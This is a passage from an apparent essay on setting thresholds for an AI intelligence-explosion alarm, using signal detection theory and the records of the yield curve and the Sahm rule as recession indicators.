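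Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, found a different weakness that affects both loss functions. Economists usually choose the threshold that would have minimised the loss on past data. Such a threshold partly fits noise and shifts whenever new data arrive, so a country can cross it without any change in the country's condition. Their simplest alternative is to convert the indicators into a probability of crisis and set the threshold for that probability in advance, based only on how the policymaker weighs false alarms against misses. A policymaker who would accept four false alarms to avoid one miss should act when the probability reaches 20%. In the 2021 version of the paper, methods of this type performed at least as well on new data as optimised thresholds, both in simulations and with real data.

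There are no past intelligence explosions to use in optimising an AI alarm's threshold, so the threshold has to be fixed in advance. Fixing it as a probability helps because, if new evidence raises the base rate, the index reading needed to trigger the alarm falls automatically, and nobody has to reopen the argument about how to weigh false alarms against missed explosions. The main weakness is that the estimated probability can't be checked against any past record.

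### Unknown base rates and costs

An obvious objection to this method is that nobody knows the numbers it requires. No intelligence explosion has happened before, so the base rate is a degree of belief rather than an observed frequency. The harm from a miss could range from a few hurried regulations to a permanent loss of human control. Even d′ is partly guesswork. Anyone can estimate the false alarm rate from readings taken in quiet months, but no dangerous month has yet been confirmed, so the hit rate depends on theory about how an explosion would begin.

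A partial answer is to fix only the false alarm rate, the one quantity that can be estimated, and accept whatever hit rate follows. Swets and colleagues list this among the legitimate goals for a threshold. A limit of one false alarm every two years allows a monthly rate of 4.2%, and with a d′ of 1.5 the hit rate is then 41% per month. But any such limit still involves implicit assumptions about the base rate and about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. At a base rate of 10%, the two-year limit is right for a single reading only if a miss is about twice as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who thinks a miss would be much worse than that should want a limit that allows more false alarms.

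Reporting the best threshold over a range of values is more informative. The next table gives the hit rate and then the false alarm rate at the best threshold for nine combinations, with d′ still at 1.5.

| Base rate | Miss costs 5 false alarms | Miss costs 20 | Miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% and 1.2% | 56% and 8.9% | 89% and 39% |
| 10% | 64% and 13% | 90% and 41% | 99% and 80% |
| 30% | 90% and 40% | 99% and 75% | Over 99% and 96% |

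The resulting alarms range from one that rarely sounds to one that is almost always on. But the threshold depends only on the odds against the event divided by how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, so people who disagree about both numbers can still agree on the threshold. A sceptic who puts the base rate at 2% but thinks a miss would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm wants almost the same threshold as someone who puts the base rate at 30% and thinks a miss would be 5 times as bad. Committees would do well to negotiate the threshold first, since they may never agree on the base rate or on how bad a miss would be.

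Other rules are meant to work without a base rate. One minimises the larger of the two error rates. With a d′ of 1.5, this sets the threshold at 0.75, where the alarm misses 23% of dangerous months and sounds in 23% of quiet ones.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) applies this rule to a simplified explosion in which each new idea makes the next one arrive slightly sooner. An observer records when ideas arrive and uses the likelihood ratio to decide between an explosion and steady growth. If each idea raises the pace by a small fraction ℓ, the number of ideas needed to bring both error rates down to 5% is about

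$$n \approx 3.19\,\ell^{-2/3}$$

If each idea raises the pace by 1%, the observer needs about 69 ideas. By then the pace has doubled, and about half of the expected time to the explosion remains. If each idea adds only 0.1%, the observer needs about 320 ideas, but by then the pace has risen by less than 40% and nearly three quarters of the time remains. An explosion made of many small steps would therefore be detectable early, which is encouraging.

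The observer in this model, however, has the advantages of seeing the exact arrival time of every idea, knowing the original pace, and having only two possibilities to choose between. The last advantage matters because, as Ord shows, without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% looks like the start of an explosion but need not be. Setting an alarm for a tenfold speed-up does not require settling whether growth will approach infinity, but it does require guessing how far an early rise will continue, and real measurements are much noisier than a list of arrival times. The 5% error rates are therefore better treated as the best a real alarm could do than as a forecast.

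Minimising the larger error rate also ignores how much harm each kind of error does, which is strange when a miss could be catastrophic. Minimax regret is better in this respect. The regret of a threshold is how much more harm it causes, on average, than the threshold one would have chosen knowing the base rate. The rule picks the threshold whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and the base rate could be anywhere from 2% to 30%. The best threshold would be 1.35 at a base rate of 2% and −0.68 at 30%. Minimax regret gives a threshold of 0.13, with a hit rate of 91% and a false alarm rate of 45%. For any base rate in that range, the average harm per reading exceeds that of the best threshold by at most a fifth of the harm of one false alarm. Someone who believed the base rate was 11% would choose the same threshold.

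So the rule still uses a base rate, which it derives from the range, and the choice of range largely determines the threshold. For example, extending the top of the range from 30% to 60% raises the false alarm rate from 45% to 60%. Minimax regret is still useful for checking a proposed threshold, because it shows how bad the outcome could be if the assumed base rate is wrong.

The most promising response is to improve the index rather than keep adjusting the threshold. With a d′ of 1.5, every threshold is unattractive. For example, limiting false alarms to one a year means missing about 45% of dangerous months. If d′ were 3, the best threshold for a base rate of 10% and a cost ratio of 5 would have a hit rate of 90%, a false alarm rate of 4.5% and a precision of 69%. Disagreement about the base rate and cost ratio would also matter less. Across the nine combinations in the last table, the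 hit rate would never fall below 77% and the false alarm rate would never exceed about 40%.

Raising d′ from 1.5 to 3 requires indicators that add new information. Four indicators that each have a d′ of 1.5 combine into an index with a d′ of 3 if their errors are independent, but only 1.8 if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.6. The hit rate is then 72% and the false alarm rate 11%, hardly better than with one indicator.

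Combining different types of measurement can improve predictions. Swets and colleagues report a study that predicted how far prostate cancer had spread. Using the patient's age alone, the area under the ROC curve was 0.58, close to chance. Adding a blood test raised it to 0.74, a tissue sample to 0.81 and a scan to 0.86. For AI, company work records, compute efficiency and tests on unreleased models might complement one another in the same way, whereas a fifth software benchmark would probably add little. Removing indicators that can mislead by themselves also helps. Ord warns that METR's time horizon can go to infinity without other measures of intelligence doing so, which could trigger a false alarm even with a carefully set threshold.

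Waiting for more data also improves an index. Averaging three monthly readings with independent errors raises d′ from 1.5 to 2.6, and the best threshold for a cost ratio of 5 then has a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 6.4%. But the third reading comes two months after the first, and two months is about a quarter of the time between a twofold and a tenfold speed-up in the central case of the full-automation model.

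## The yield curve as an early warning

The inputs to an AI alarm's threshold are mostly guesses, but recession forecasters have used one leading indicator, the yield curve, long enough to see how a simple threshold performs. The curve plots the interest rates on a government's bonds against the time until the government repays them. It usually slopes upwards because investors want more interest for longer loans. When short-term rates rise above long-term rates, the curve is inverted. The usual measure is the term spread, the rate on ten-year US Treasury bonds minus the rate on three-month Treasury bills, which is negative during an inversion.

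*The Yield Curve as a Leading Indicator* (Estrella, 2005) explains why an inversion might precede a recession. A ten-year rate is roughly the average of the short-term rates that investors expect over the next ten years, plus a term premium for tying up their money. Suppose the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed) has raised the short-term rate to 5% to fight inflation, and investors expect it to stay there for two years and then fall to 3%. The average is 3.4%. With a term premium of half a point, the ten-year rate is 3.9% and the spread is −1.1 points. The high short-term rate slows the economy by making borrowing expensive, and investors often expect cuts because they believe a slowdown is coming.

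Economists disagree about how much each part matters. Estrella thinks the curve and the economy influence each other. Engstrom and Sharpe (2022), in *(Don't Fear) The Yield Curve, Reprise*, argue that the curve predicts recessions only because it reflects investors' existing pessimism, so an inversion is not independent evidence of a recession.

### From a spread to a probability

In 1996 Estrella and Mishkin, in *The Yield Curve as a Predictor of U.S. Recessions*, used a probit model to convert the spread into a probability of recession. The New York Fed (2025), the Federal Reserve's New York branch, publishes a monthly version with coefficients estimated from data for 1959 to 2009:

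$$P = \Phi(-0.5333 - 0.6330\,S)$$

S is the month's average spread in percentage points, and Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal distribution that lies below x. P is the probability that the economy will be in recession twelve months later, which is not quite the same as the probability that a recession will start within a year.

In May 2023 the spread was about −1.71 points. Multiplying by −0.6330 gives 1.082, and subtracting 0.5333 leaves 0.549. About 70.9% of a normal distribution lies below that value. This matches the New York Fed figure of 70.85% reported by Benzinga (2023), which was the highest reading since 1982.

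The probability of a recession is only 30% when the spread is zero, the point where the curve inverts. Under signal detection theory, an alarm at 30% is right if a miss is about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, the right threshold is 50%, which requires a spread of −0.84. Few people who treat an inversion as a recession warning have made this calculation. Estrella concedes that there is no theoretical reason to treat zero as the point where danger begins.

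The coefficients also depend on which years of data are used to estimate them. For a month with a yield spread of −1.71 points, Estrella and Mishkin's 1996 table implies a recession probability of about 76%, and coefficients from 2006 quoted in *An Introduction to Predicting Recessions* give 74%. A 2023 post on Econbrowser, the economist Menzie Chinn's blog, gives 86% for the same month, using data from 1986 onwards. All three estimates would have set off an alarm at 50%, but only the Econbrowser estimate would have set off one at 80%.

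To imitate a forecaster at work, Estrella and Mishkin estimated their model on data up to a given quarter, made a forecast, then added a quarter of data and repeated the process. They compared the spread with share prices and two indexes of leading indicators, one of them a forerunner of today's Leading Economic Index. The indexes were better one quarter ahead, but the spread was better at two quarters and beyond. Six quarters ahead, share prices and the indexes had no predictive value.

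The weakest signal came before the recession of 1990–91, when the estimated probability four quarters ahead reached only 25%. Estrella and Mishkin still consider this a relatively strong warning, because the estimate was usually below 10% in quiet times. A committee that waited for 50% would not have raised an alarm before that recession.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Campbell Harvey, the economist whose dissertation linked the yield curve to later growth, described its record since 1968 as "8 for 8" with no false alarms, according to Bloomberg's *Pioneering Yield-Curve Economist Sees US Able to Dodge Recession* (2023). The eight recessions are those from 1969 to 2020. Starting in 1968 leaves out 1966, when the curve inverted and no recession followed. *The Yield Curve… Again* (2024), an analysis by the Canadian bank BMO, goes back further and finds that the ten-year minus three-month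 spread missed the recessions of 1957 and 1960. It also examines the ten-year minus two-year spread, which the financial press quotes more often.

| Spread and count | Recessions preceded by inversion | Recessions missed | Inversions without a recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year minus three-month, since 1968, Harvey's eight plus the 2022 inversion | 8 | 0 | 1 (2022) |
| Ten-year minus three-month, since 1957, BMO | 7 | 2 (1957, 1960) | 2 (1966, 2022) |
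| Ten-year minus two-year, since 1980, BMO | 5 | 0 | 2 (1998, 2022) |

BMO leaves out the 2020 recession because a pandemic caused it. The curve had inverted in 2019, but bond investors could not have foreseen the virus, so counting 2020 as a hit would credit the curve for a coincidence. Without 2020, the ten-year minus three-month spread has a hit rate and a precision of seven in nine since 1957.

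The count also depends on how long an inversion must last. The CFA Institute's *The Predictive Power of the Yield Curve* (2023) counts 76 separate inversions since February 1977, some only a day long, and six recessions. BMO requires a negative average over at least one month, which removes most of these inversions. Requiring two months would also have removed the false alarm of 1998, when the ten-year minus two-year spread averaged −0.02 points for one month.

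Even with monthly averages, the margin for error is small. According to Estrella, the ten-year rate fell at least 0.12 percentage points below the three-month rate before every recession between 1960 and 2005. In September 1998 it came within 0.12 points of falling below the three-month rate, and no recession followed. The weakest correct signal and this near-false alarm were about a quarter of a point apart. The difference between the two rates changes by more than that on about 2.5% of days.

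The horizon, meaning how long forecasters wait before they call an alarm false, matters just as much. According to BMO, the ten-year minus three-month spread inverted 6 to 17 months before earlier recessions, 12 on average, and the ten-year minus two-year spread inverted 11 to 23 months before them. The first spread inverted in November 2022 and the second in July 2022. By these ranges, a recession should have begun by April 2024 on the first measure and by June 2024 on the second.

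In August 2024, about 20 months into the alarm, Harvey said that lead times had ranged from 6 to 23 months (Ma, 2024, *The tail wags the dog*). This matches BMO's two ranges combined, and it meant the signal could still come true. Some forecasters also watch for the end of an inversion. BMO calculated that the ten-year minus two-year spread's return above zero in September 2024 pointed to a recession by July 2025 at the latest, though it expected this signal to be false too. No recession came, and in September 2026, 46 months after the first of BMO's 2022 signals for the ten-year minus three-month spread, Chinn agreed in *Bond Yields* (2026) that most people would now call the inversion a false positive.

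A long horizon also makes a worthless indicator look better. The United States has had a recession every 64 months on average since the Second World War, according to Liberty Street Economics' *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (2025). If recessions came at random at that rate, 17% of meaningless alarms would be followed by a recession within 12 months, and 30% within 23 months. Inversions also tend to come late in an economic expansion, when a recession is more likely anyway (Econlib, 2024).

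The yield curve has been a less reliable predictor of recessions in other countries. Econbrowser's *Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions?*, a guest study of several rich countries, finds that some recessions occurred without a preceding inversion. Every country in its sample except Japan had an inversion in 2022, but recessions did not consistently follow. *The Predictive Power of the Term Spread and Financial Variables* (Chinn and Ferrara, 2024) finds that the curve explains particularly little in emerging economies. The curve was also less reliable in the United States before 1950. Until about 1930, short-term rates there were higher than long-term rates on average, so an alarm triggered by inversion would have been on most of the time.

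### Why no recession followed the 2022 inversion

In June 2024, when the predicted recession had not yet appeared, Econbrowser (2024) listed four possible explanations: the recession had begun but did not yet show in preliminary data, it was still coming, the model was wrong, or the outcome was due to chance. The first two are no longer tenable. Chance remains possible, since a recession correctly given a 71% probability would still not happen 29% of the time. Most research has looked for a fault in the model.

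One possible explanation is a lower term premium, the extra interest investors require for holding long bonds. When the premium is low, the curve can invert without anyone expecting a downturn. BMO says the Fed's large purchases of long-term bonds, its formal inflation target and a fall in the interest rate that investors consider normal all flattened the curve after 2008. Econbrowser's *Recession Probabilities in Light of the Ever-Receding Recession* (2024) reports that, in 2024, a model that removed an estimate of the term premium did not put the probability of recession above 50%.

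But the correction that fixes the latest failure makes earlier forecasts worse. The Federal Reserve's *Unpredictable Recessions, Accessible Data* (2021) shows that removing the term premium from the spread lowers the area under the ROC curve, in one case from 0.90 to 0.82. The term premium is therefore probably not the right explanation for the latest failure.

Engstrom and Sharpe prefer a different spread altogether. Their near-term forward spread is the three-month interest rate that the bond market implies for six quarters from now, minus the current three-month rate. The implied rate comes from two bond yields:

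$$f_6 = 7y_7 - 6y_6$$

Here y₆ and y₇ are the annual yields on bonds that mature in six and seven quarters. If y₆ is 4.1% and y₇ is 4.0%, the implied rate for the quarter between them is 28.0 − 24.6, or 3.4%. With a current three-month rate of 4.5%, the near-term spread is −1.1 points, which means investors expect the Fed to cut rates substantially within 18 months.

In Engstrom and Sharpe's tests, the ten-year minus two-year spread added no information about recessions beyond the near-term spread. The two gave opposite signals in March 2022. The ten-year minus two-year spread had fallen to about a quarter of a point, causing alarm in the press, while the near-term spread had risen above two points because investors expected the Fed to raise rates.

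The near-term spread has its own weakness. Engstrom and Sharpe pointed out in advance that investors might expect rate cuts because inflation is falling, with no recession in sight. Inflation did fall, from 9.1% in mid-2022 to 2.9% by the summer of 2024. An inversion for this reason would be good news, but the near-term spread alone cannot distinguish it from one caused by fear of a downturn.

The best-supported explanation for the false alarm involves debt. Chinn (2026), in *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession*, describes tests he and Ferrara ran on US data. The spread alone explains 33% of the variation in recessions before 2020 but only 26% when later years are included. Adding an estimate of the term premium barely helps. Adding the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on debt payments, raises the figure to 57% and removes the false alarm.

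This fits how higher interest rates slow the economy, which is partly by raising people's debt payments. According to U.S. Bank, most US homeowners in 2022 had low-rate fixed mortgages and many companies had locked in low rates. So many borrowers' payments stayed the same even as the short-term rate rose and the curve inverted.

Explanations found after a failure deserve suspicion, but two facts support this one. Other economists had proposed the debt service ratio by 2020, before the failure. The model also predicts no recession in 2024 when Chinn and Ferrara estimate it only on data from before 2020. However, Estrella's review of earlier research reported that adding other indicators to the spread usually made forecasts worse on new data, and the debt service ratio has not yet been tested on a new recession.

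### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A correct warning can also look false because people acted on it. Econlib argues that if an infallible recession indicator existed, the Fed would respond by changing interest rates, making the recession less likely and the indicator fallible. Similarly, Harvey argued in January 2023 that the curve had become so well known that an inversion led companies and households to save more and postpone risky investments, which would help the economy avoid a severe slump.

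The Fed's part of this argument explains 2023 poorly, because Fed officials kept interest rates high after the curve inverted, and their forecasts at the end of 2022 showed further increases and no cuts before 2024. Precautions by companies may have helped, but nobody in this debate has measured how much. By August 2024, Harvey was describing the inversion as a "causal mechanism" that slowed growth, because chief executives who saw it were less likely to make large investments. Engstrom and Sharpe also warn that fear of an inversion could make a downturn worse. Unless someone estimates the size of these reactions beforehand, people can use them to explain a recession, a mild slowdown or no slowdown.

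The 2019 inversion shows how hard such cases are to score. The near-term spread inverted early that year, and in July the Fed cut interest rates as insurance against a slowdown. The pandemic arrived before anyone could tell whether the cut had been enough. The inversion now counts as a correct warning in statistical models, although the pandemic caused the recession that followed and the rate cut may have averted the one investors feared.

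Preventing the recessions that an alarm predicts can make the alarm look unreliable. Suppose an alarm sounds ten times, and a recession would have followed eight of those times if nobody had responded. If the response prevents six of the eight, the record shows two hits and eight false alarms. The alarm's precision appears to be 20%, though it would have been 80% without the response. An economist who re-estimates the model on this record will conclude that the indicator is weak, and the model will give a weaker warning next time.

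### Applying the record to AI

Before it first sounds, an AI alarm needs a horizon, the period within which an explosion must follow for the alarm to count as correct. In the full-automation model, the time from a twofold to a tenfold speed-up ranges from a few months to more than three years, depending on r. With a 12-month horizon, an alarm would count as false in the slower cases even though an explosion followed. If the horizon were long enough to cover those cases, it would take more than three years to confirm that an alarm was false. A reasonable compromise would be to score every alarm at 12 and 24 months and publish both results. Whoever runs the alarm should also decide whether a signal that stays on for a year counts as one alarm or twelve.

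The indicator should also have a mechanism whose steps people can check individually. The yield curve had a plausible mechanism, but it still failed when higher interest rates did not raise many borrowers' payments. Forecasters could have watched debt payments in 2022. Similarly, automating research tasks could fail to speed up AI progress if compute for experiments ran short, so an AI alarm's operator could track how long researchers wait to run experiments.

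The relation between the indicator and the event it predicts will probably change faster for AI than it did for interest rates, where changes in central banking took decades. A new training method could change what a given level of automation means within months. The operator should therefore re-estimate the relation on a fixed schedule and keep the existing formula between revisions, because revisions made only after a failure tend to be tailored to that failure.

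An alarm is hardest to score when companies slow down in response and no explosion follows. Scoring it as a hit would let the operator claim every false alarm as a success, but scoring it as a false alarm would penalize the operator for warnings that worked. Before anyone responds, the operator should publish the probability of an explosion with and without the planned response, and name the evidence that will settle the question later. If only one company pauses, similar companies that kept going offer a rough comparison, and the alarm was probably false if their progress never accelerates. If every company pauses, that comparison isn't available, and the best remaining evidence would come from small supervised trials that measure how much the paused systems speed up research.

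The curve kept much of its credibility after 2022. *Why the Treasury yield curve is important* (Phillips, 2026) reports that investors were watching it again in September 2026 because of its strong record. An AI alarm would have no earlier correct warnings, so its first false alarm could damage its credibility far more.

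## The Sahm rule as a simple trigger

Forecasters use the yield curve to look about a year ahead. The Sahm rule serves a more modest purpose, which is to detect a recession soon after it starts. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the US unemployment rate is at least 0.50 percentage points above its low of the previous twelve months. If ū is the three-month average, the reading for month t is

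$$S_t = \bar u_t - \min(\bar u_{t-1}, \dots, \bar u_{t-12})$$

In May, June and July 2024 the unemployment rate was 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%, so the three-month average for July was 4.13%. The lowest three-month average in the previous twelve months was 3.60%. The difference was 0.53 percentage points, enough for the rule to signal a recession.

Averaging over three months smooths out one-month flukes. Comparing the average with a recent low, rather than a fixed level such as 5%, allows for slow changes in the normal unemployment rate.

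### A trigger for stimulus payments

The economist Claudia Sahm, then at the Federal Reserve Board, proposed the rule in 2019 in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*. She wanted the government to send people money early in a recession without first negotiating a new law. Once the rule triggered, payments worth 0.7% of GDP would go out automatically, and more would follow in later years if unemployment rose by another two percentage points. Officials would design the payments and collect addresses beforehand. In 2008, the tax authority estimated that it would need 60 days just to program its computers.

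The unemployment rate works as a trigger because the government publishes it within days of the end of the month and barely revises it, whereas GDP figures arrive later and change a lot. Unemployment also lags behind the economy, so Sahm conceded that it gives little advance warning. That matters less for stimulus payments, which are meant to replace spending that a recession has already begun to reduce. Sahm preferred unemployment to the yield curve because financial indicators tend to produce more false alarms. She also offered a weaker version, in which the trigger would make Congress vote on payments it had already designed.

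### The record since 1959

Popular accounts of the rule's record disagree. *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) gives it an accuracy of 100% for recessions since the early 1970s, but that figure is a hit rate, which leaves out false alarms. U.S. Bank describes 2024 as the rule's first failure on record, but *Rising unemployment does not mean recession is inevitable* (Atkinson, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas) finds that first-published data crossed the threshold in November 1959 and November 1976 without correctly signalling a recession.

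Both false alarms are easy to overlook. The Federal Reserve's real-time series starts in December 1959, according to CEIC's *United States Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, one month too late to include the first. The second disappears in revised data. *Has the Recession Started?* (Michaillat and Saez, 2024) used revised data and found no false alarms between 1960 and 2022.

The rule has caught all nine recessions since 1960 and raised three false alarms, including one in 2024, for a precision of 75%. Counting the 1959 alarm as false is debatable, because a recession began six months later. No recession had started when the rule triggered, but a government that acted on the alarm would only have been early.

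Sahm found that in the six recessions from 1973 to 2008, the rule would have triggered within three months of the start on average. NBER takes 7.3 months to announce a recession, so the rule signals one about four months sooner. But it doesn't give advance notice. Atkinson found that in every recession, output growth had slowed to near zero or turned negative by the quarter when unemployment crossed the threshold. In the false alarms and near misses, output kept growing at a solid pace.

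### Thresholds of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5

The Goldman Sachs economist Edward McKelvey created the same indicator before Sahm, with a threshold of 0.30, according to *Claudia Sahm's Recession Denial Theory Flunks a Simple Data Test* by the blogger Mike Shedlock, who writes as Mish. Shedlock prefers 0.4 as a compromise. The encyclopaedia article *Sahm rule* reports his estimate that this threshold cuts the average delay from about three months to one.

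Recent readings show that the shorter delay comes with false alarms. In the Federal Reserve's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, the reading reached 0.33 in October 2023, fell to 0.20 by January 2024, then rose from 0.30 in March to 0.43 in June and 0.53 in July. It later fell, returned to 0.43 in November 2025, and fell again. No recession followed any of these rises.

The next table combines those readings with Atkinson's two false alarms and two near misses, in 1967 and 2003, assuming both near misses exceeded 0.4. The counts are minimums because lower thresholds may have produced other false alarms.

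| Threshold | False alarms since 1959 | Precision, with nine hits | Average delay | First alarm in 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 75% | About 3 months | July 2024 |
| 0.4 | At least 6 | At most 60% | About 1 month | June 2024 |
| 0.3 | At least 7 | At most 56% | 1 month or less | October 2023 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 triggers the alarm about two months earlier but at least doubles the false alarms. That is probably not worthwhile for a stimulus programme, but it could be for a central bank. Employ America, a research group, argues that an indicator with some false alarms is preferable when the goal is to avoid a recession, because proof that one has started comes too late.

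The right threshold also varies by country. The OECD's *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026) tested the rule in 32 countries, using the threshold that best fitted each country's history. Japan's was 0.1. Even with these fitted thresholds, 37% of alarms had no recession within a year on either side, and the rule missed 31% of recessions on average. Almost half of the correct alarms came after the recession had begun. The rule's good record in the United States seems to depend a lot on how unemployment behaves there.

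### The false alarm of July 2024

Before the rule triggered, Sahm predicted in Axios' *America's recession indicators are more busted than ever* that it would "fall victim" to the unusual post-pandemic economy. Unemployment can rise because people lose their jobs or because more people start looking for work, and the rule can trigger in either case. Suppose 160 million people are in the labour force and 6.4 million of them, or 4.0%, are unemployed. If a million immigrants arrive and start looking for work, the rate rises to 4.6% although nobody has lost a job. If it stays there for three months, the rule triggers.

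The July figures, published on 2 August 2024, showed that employers had added only 114,000 jobs. US share prices fell that day, with the Nasdaq down 2.4%. But Daniel reports that 420,000 people also joined the labour force in July. That is a quarter of one percent of the labour force, so these entrants could account for the whole rise in the unemployment rate from 4.1% to 4.3% if most of them were still looking for work. If the rate had stayed at 4.1%, the reading would have been 0.47 and the rule would not have triggered.

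Sahm told Daniel that she did not believe the economy was in recession, because household income was growing and consumer spending was holding up. But she thought the labour market was weakening seriously and that the Fed should already have begun cutting interest rates. Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair, had called the rule a "statistical regularity" a few days earlier.

No recession followed. The Fed cut rates by half a point in September, and the reading fell to 0.43 by October and 0.27 by February 2025. The cut can hardly explain the first part of that fall, because lower rates take many months to affect hiring. So the rule gave a false alarm rather than a correct warning of a recession that the Fed then prevented.

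Under Sahm's proposal, the alarm would have triggered about $200 billion in payments. Whether it went off in July would have depended on rounding. The official rule uses unemployment rates rounded to one decimal place. With unrounded rates, Michaillat and Saez get 0.49 for July, just below the threshold, and 0.54 for August, just above it. Atkinson points out that the labour market hardly differs between 0.49 and 0.51.

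Other data could have shown at the time that the alarm was false. In the autumn of 2024, Atkinson noted that forecasters expected growth of about 2%, layoffs were stable and household wealth was rising, unlike in earlier recessions. A weakness of these checks is that Atkinson chose them after seeing how a handful of past episodes turned out, but they gave the right answer in 2024 before the outcome was known. Job growth, the most obvious check, would have been a poor one, because it stayed positive in the first months of the 1970 and 1974 recessions and turned negative in 1959 and 2003, when there was no recession.

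### Adding job vacancies

Michaillat and Saez tried to make the rule faster and more reliable. In a recession unemployment rises and job vacancies fall, so they also measure how far the three-month average of the vacancy rate has dropped below its twelve-month high. Their indicator is the smaller of the unemployment rise and the vacancy drop. A harmless blip in one series then has no effect unless the other moves at the same time.

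The indicator is less noisy, so a lower threshold of 0.3 produced no false alarms between 1960 and 2022. On revised data, the average delay fell from 2.1 months to 0.8, although the indicator rises more slowly than unemployment alone.

They also added a second threshold. The lower one, 0.3, is the lowest value that would have caused no false alarms, and the upper one, 0.8, is the highest that would have missed no recessions. Michaillat and Saez assume that a recession starts when the indicator x crosses some fixed but unknown line, which is equally likely to be anywhere between the two. The probability that a recession has started is then

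$$p = \frac{x - 0.3}{0.8 - 0.3}$$

In August 2024 the indicator was 0.54, which gives a recession probability of 48%. This probability is sensitive to the historical data used to set the thresholds, although it looks more informative than a simple yes or no. When Michaillat and Saez extended their data back to 1929, they had to lower the upper threshold to 0.6 to avoid missing the recession of 1937. That change raised the probability for August 2024 to 80%, even though the 2024 data were the same.

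Employ America objects to the formula, which gives a probability of zero at a reading of 0.3. Yet every past reading above 0.3 had come during a recession, which would suggest a probability near 100%. Below 0.3 the true probability is also above zero, because the indicator usually crosses 0.3 after a recession has begun. The formula measures uncertainty about where the threshold is, but someone weighing false alarms against misses needs an estimate of how often recessions accompany a given reading.

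The new rule also raised a false alarm in 2024, and its lower threshold made the alarm come in the spring, months before Sahm's. Vacancies had been falling since 2022 from an extraordinary peak after the pandemic, so the second condition was already met when unemployment began to rise. In August the combined indicator and the unemployment reading were both 0.54, so the vacancy data were contributing nothing.

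### Better rules or better hindsight

Michaillat (2025), in *Early and Accurate Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier*, extended the search by having a computer build millions of rules that smooth and combine the same two series in different ways. More than two million of them detected all 15 recessions from 1929 to 2021 with no false alarms. To choose among these, Michaillat compared the rules on their average delay and on how much the delay varied from one recession to the next. The frontier consists of the rules that no other rule beats on both measures. A government that needs more notice would choose an earlier but less consistent rule from the frontier than a government that can act quickly.

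Michaillat averaged seven rules from the frontier and got a 71% probability that the United States was in recession in May 2025, but it was not. The method had passed its backtests, in which rules chosen on data up to 1964, 1984 or 2004 caught every later recession without a false alarm. But those three versions put the probability for May 2025 at 25%, 83% and 58%. That spread should have been a warning that the perfect records of two million rules on past recessions were weak evidence about a new case.

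A revision of the paper, with data up to August 2026, tests the approach more strictly. At each date, the algorithm could use only earlier data to choose both its rule and its method for choosing rules. It detected all six recessions since 1978, but gave a 100% probability of recession in July 2024. Of the 34 methods for choosing a rule, the seven that picked the rules with the earliest detections in past data ranked last. The single earliest rule would have reported a near-certain recession for almost all of 2023 and 2024.

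The revised algorithm gives 2024 a recession probability of zero, but only because Michaillat added 2024 to the data it must fit. The indicator peaked at 0.47 in that episode, so the lower threshold is now 0.47, and the upper one is 0.53. The highest peak without a recession is therefore 0.06 points below the peak in the mildest recession.

Using vacancies seems to improve the rule. Michaillat and Saez set the 0.3 threshold on data from 1960 onwards, and it also worked on the six recessions between 1929 and 1959, where the Sahm rule breaks down. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) also finds fewer false alarms with vacancies than without. The claimed gain in speed is much less certain, because it came from lowering the threshold as far as past data allowed, and the lower threshold failed its first new test.

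### A similar trigger for AI

An alarm for AI could take almost the same form as the Sahm rule. For example, it could sound when a company's average pace of software progress over three months is at least twice its slowest three-month average of the previous year. Anyone with the data could check the result, and nobody could quietly reinterpret it.

This matters because experts always have reasons to think that a signal is wrong. When the Sahm rule triggered in 2024, the doubters were right. But in August 2008, four months after the rule would have triggered, the economist Edward Leamer circulated a paper arguing that there was no chance the economy was in recession. The economy was already eight months into its worst recession since the 1930s. A simple rule forces doubters to explain their reasons in public, though it can't settle the argument.

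An AI alarm should not copy the Sahm rule's comparison with the past year. That comparison works for unemployment, which goes up and down, but it can miss an acceleration that builds slowly. In the full-automation model with r at 1.07, the pace of progress takes 47 months to double. An alarm set to go off when the pace doubles from a fixed baseline would do so then, 38 months before a tenfold speed-up. An alarm that compared the pace only with the past year would not go off until month 82, when progress was already almost eight times as fast as at the start and the tenfold speed-up was less than three months away.

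A trigger of this type is coincident, so it suits responses that are prepared in advance and can start within days, such as a pause in one company's training runs. Sahm's weaker version may also be useful, since a legislature reluctant to bind itself to a formula might still agree to vote within a week of the signal on measures it had already drafted.

A second condition can screen out harmless causes of a faster pace, such as a large delivery of chips, but only if that condition is not already met. Requiring a minimum share of AI-written code would add nothing at Anthropic, where AI already writes most of the code, just as requiring falling job vacancies added nothing to the Sahm rule in 2024. Requiring a minimum share of research done with only high-level supervision would work better while that share is still low.

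An automatic response needs an exact threshold, even though readings just above and just below it mean nearly the same thing. The operator can prevent disputes like the one over 0.49 and 0.53 by fixing the rounding and the version of the data beforehand, and by publishing the margin of error with each reading. The rule should also cover missing data. The real-time series has no value for October 2025, when a government shutdown stopped the unemployment survey, and the next reading was the highest in about a year. A company nearing the threshold would have a motive to report late, so an unexplained gap should count as a reason to investigate.

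## Detecting a change of pace in noisy data

A trigger like the Sahm rule uses only the latest three-month average. It won't fire if the pace of AI progress stays a little high for a year but below the threshold, even though the readings together are good evidence of a speed-up. A better method would add up the evidence as it arrives. It would also have to handle a lot of noise, because the pace is the slope of a trend, and errors in any two capability measurements both affect the slope between them.

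### Adding up the evidence

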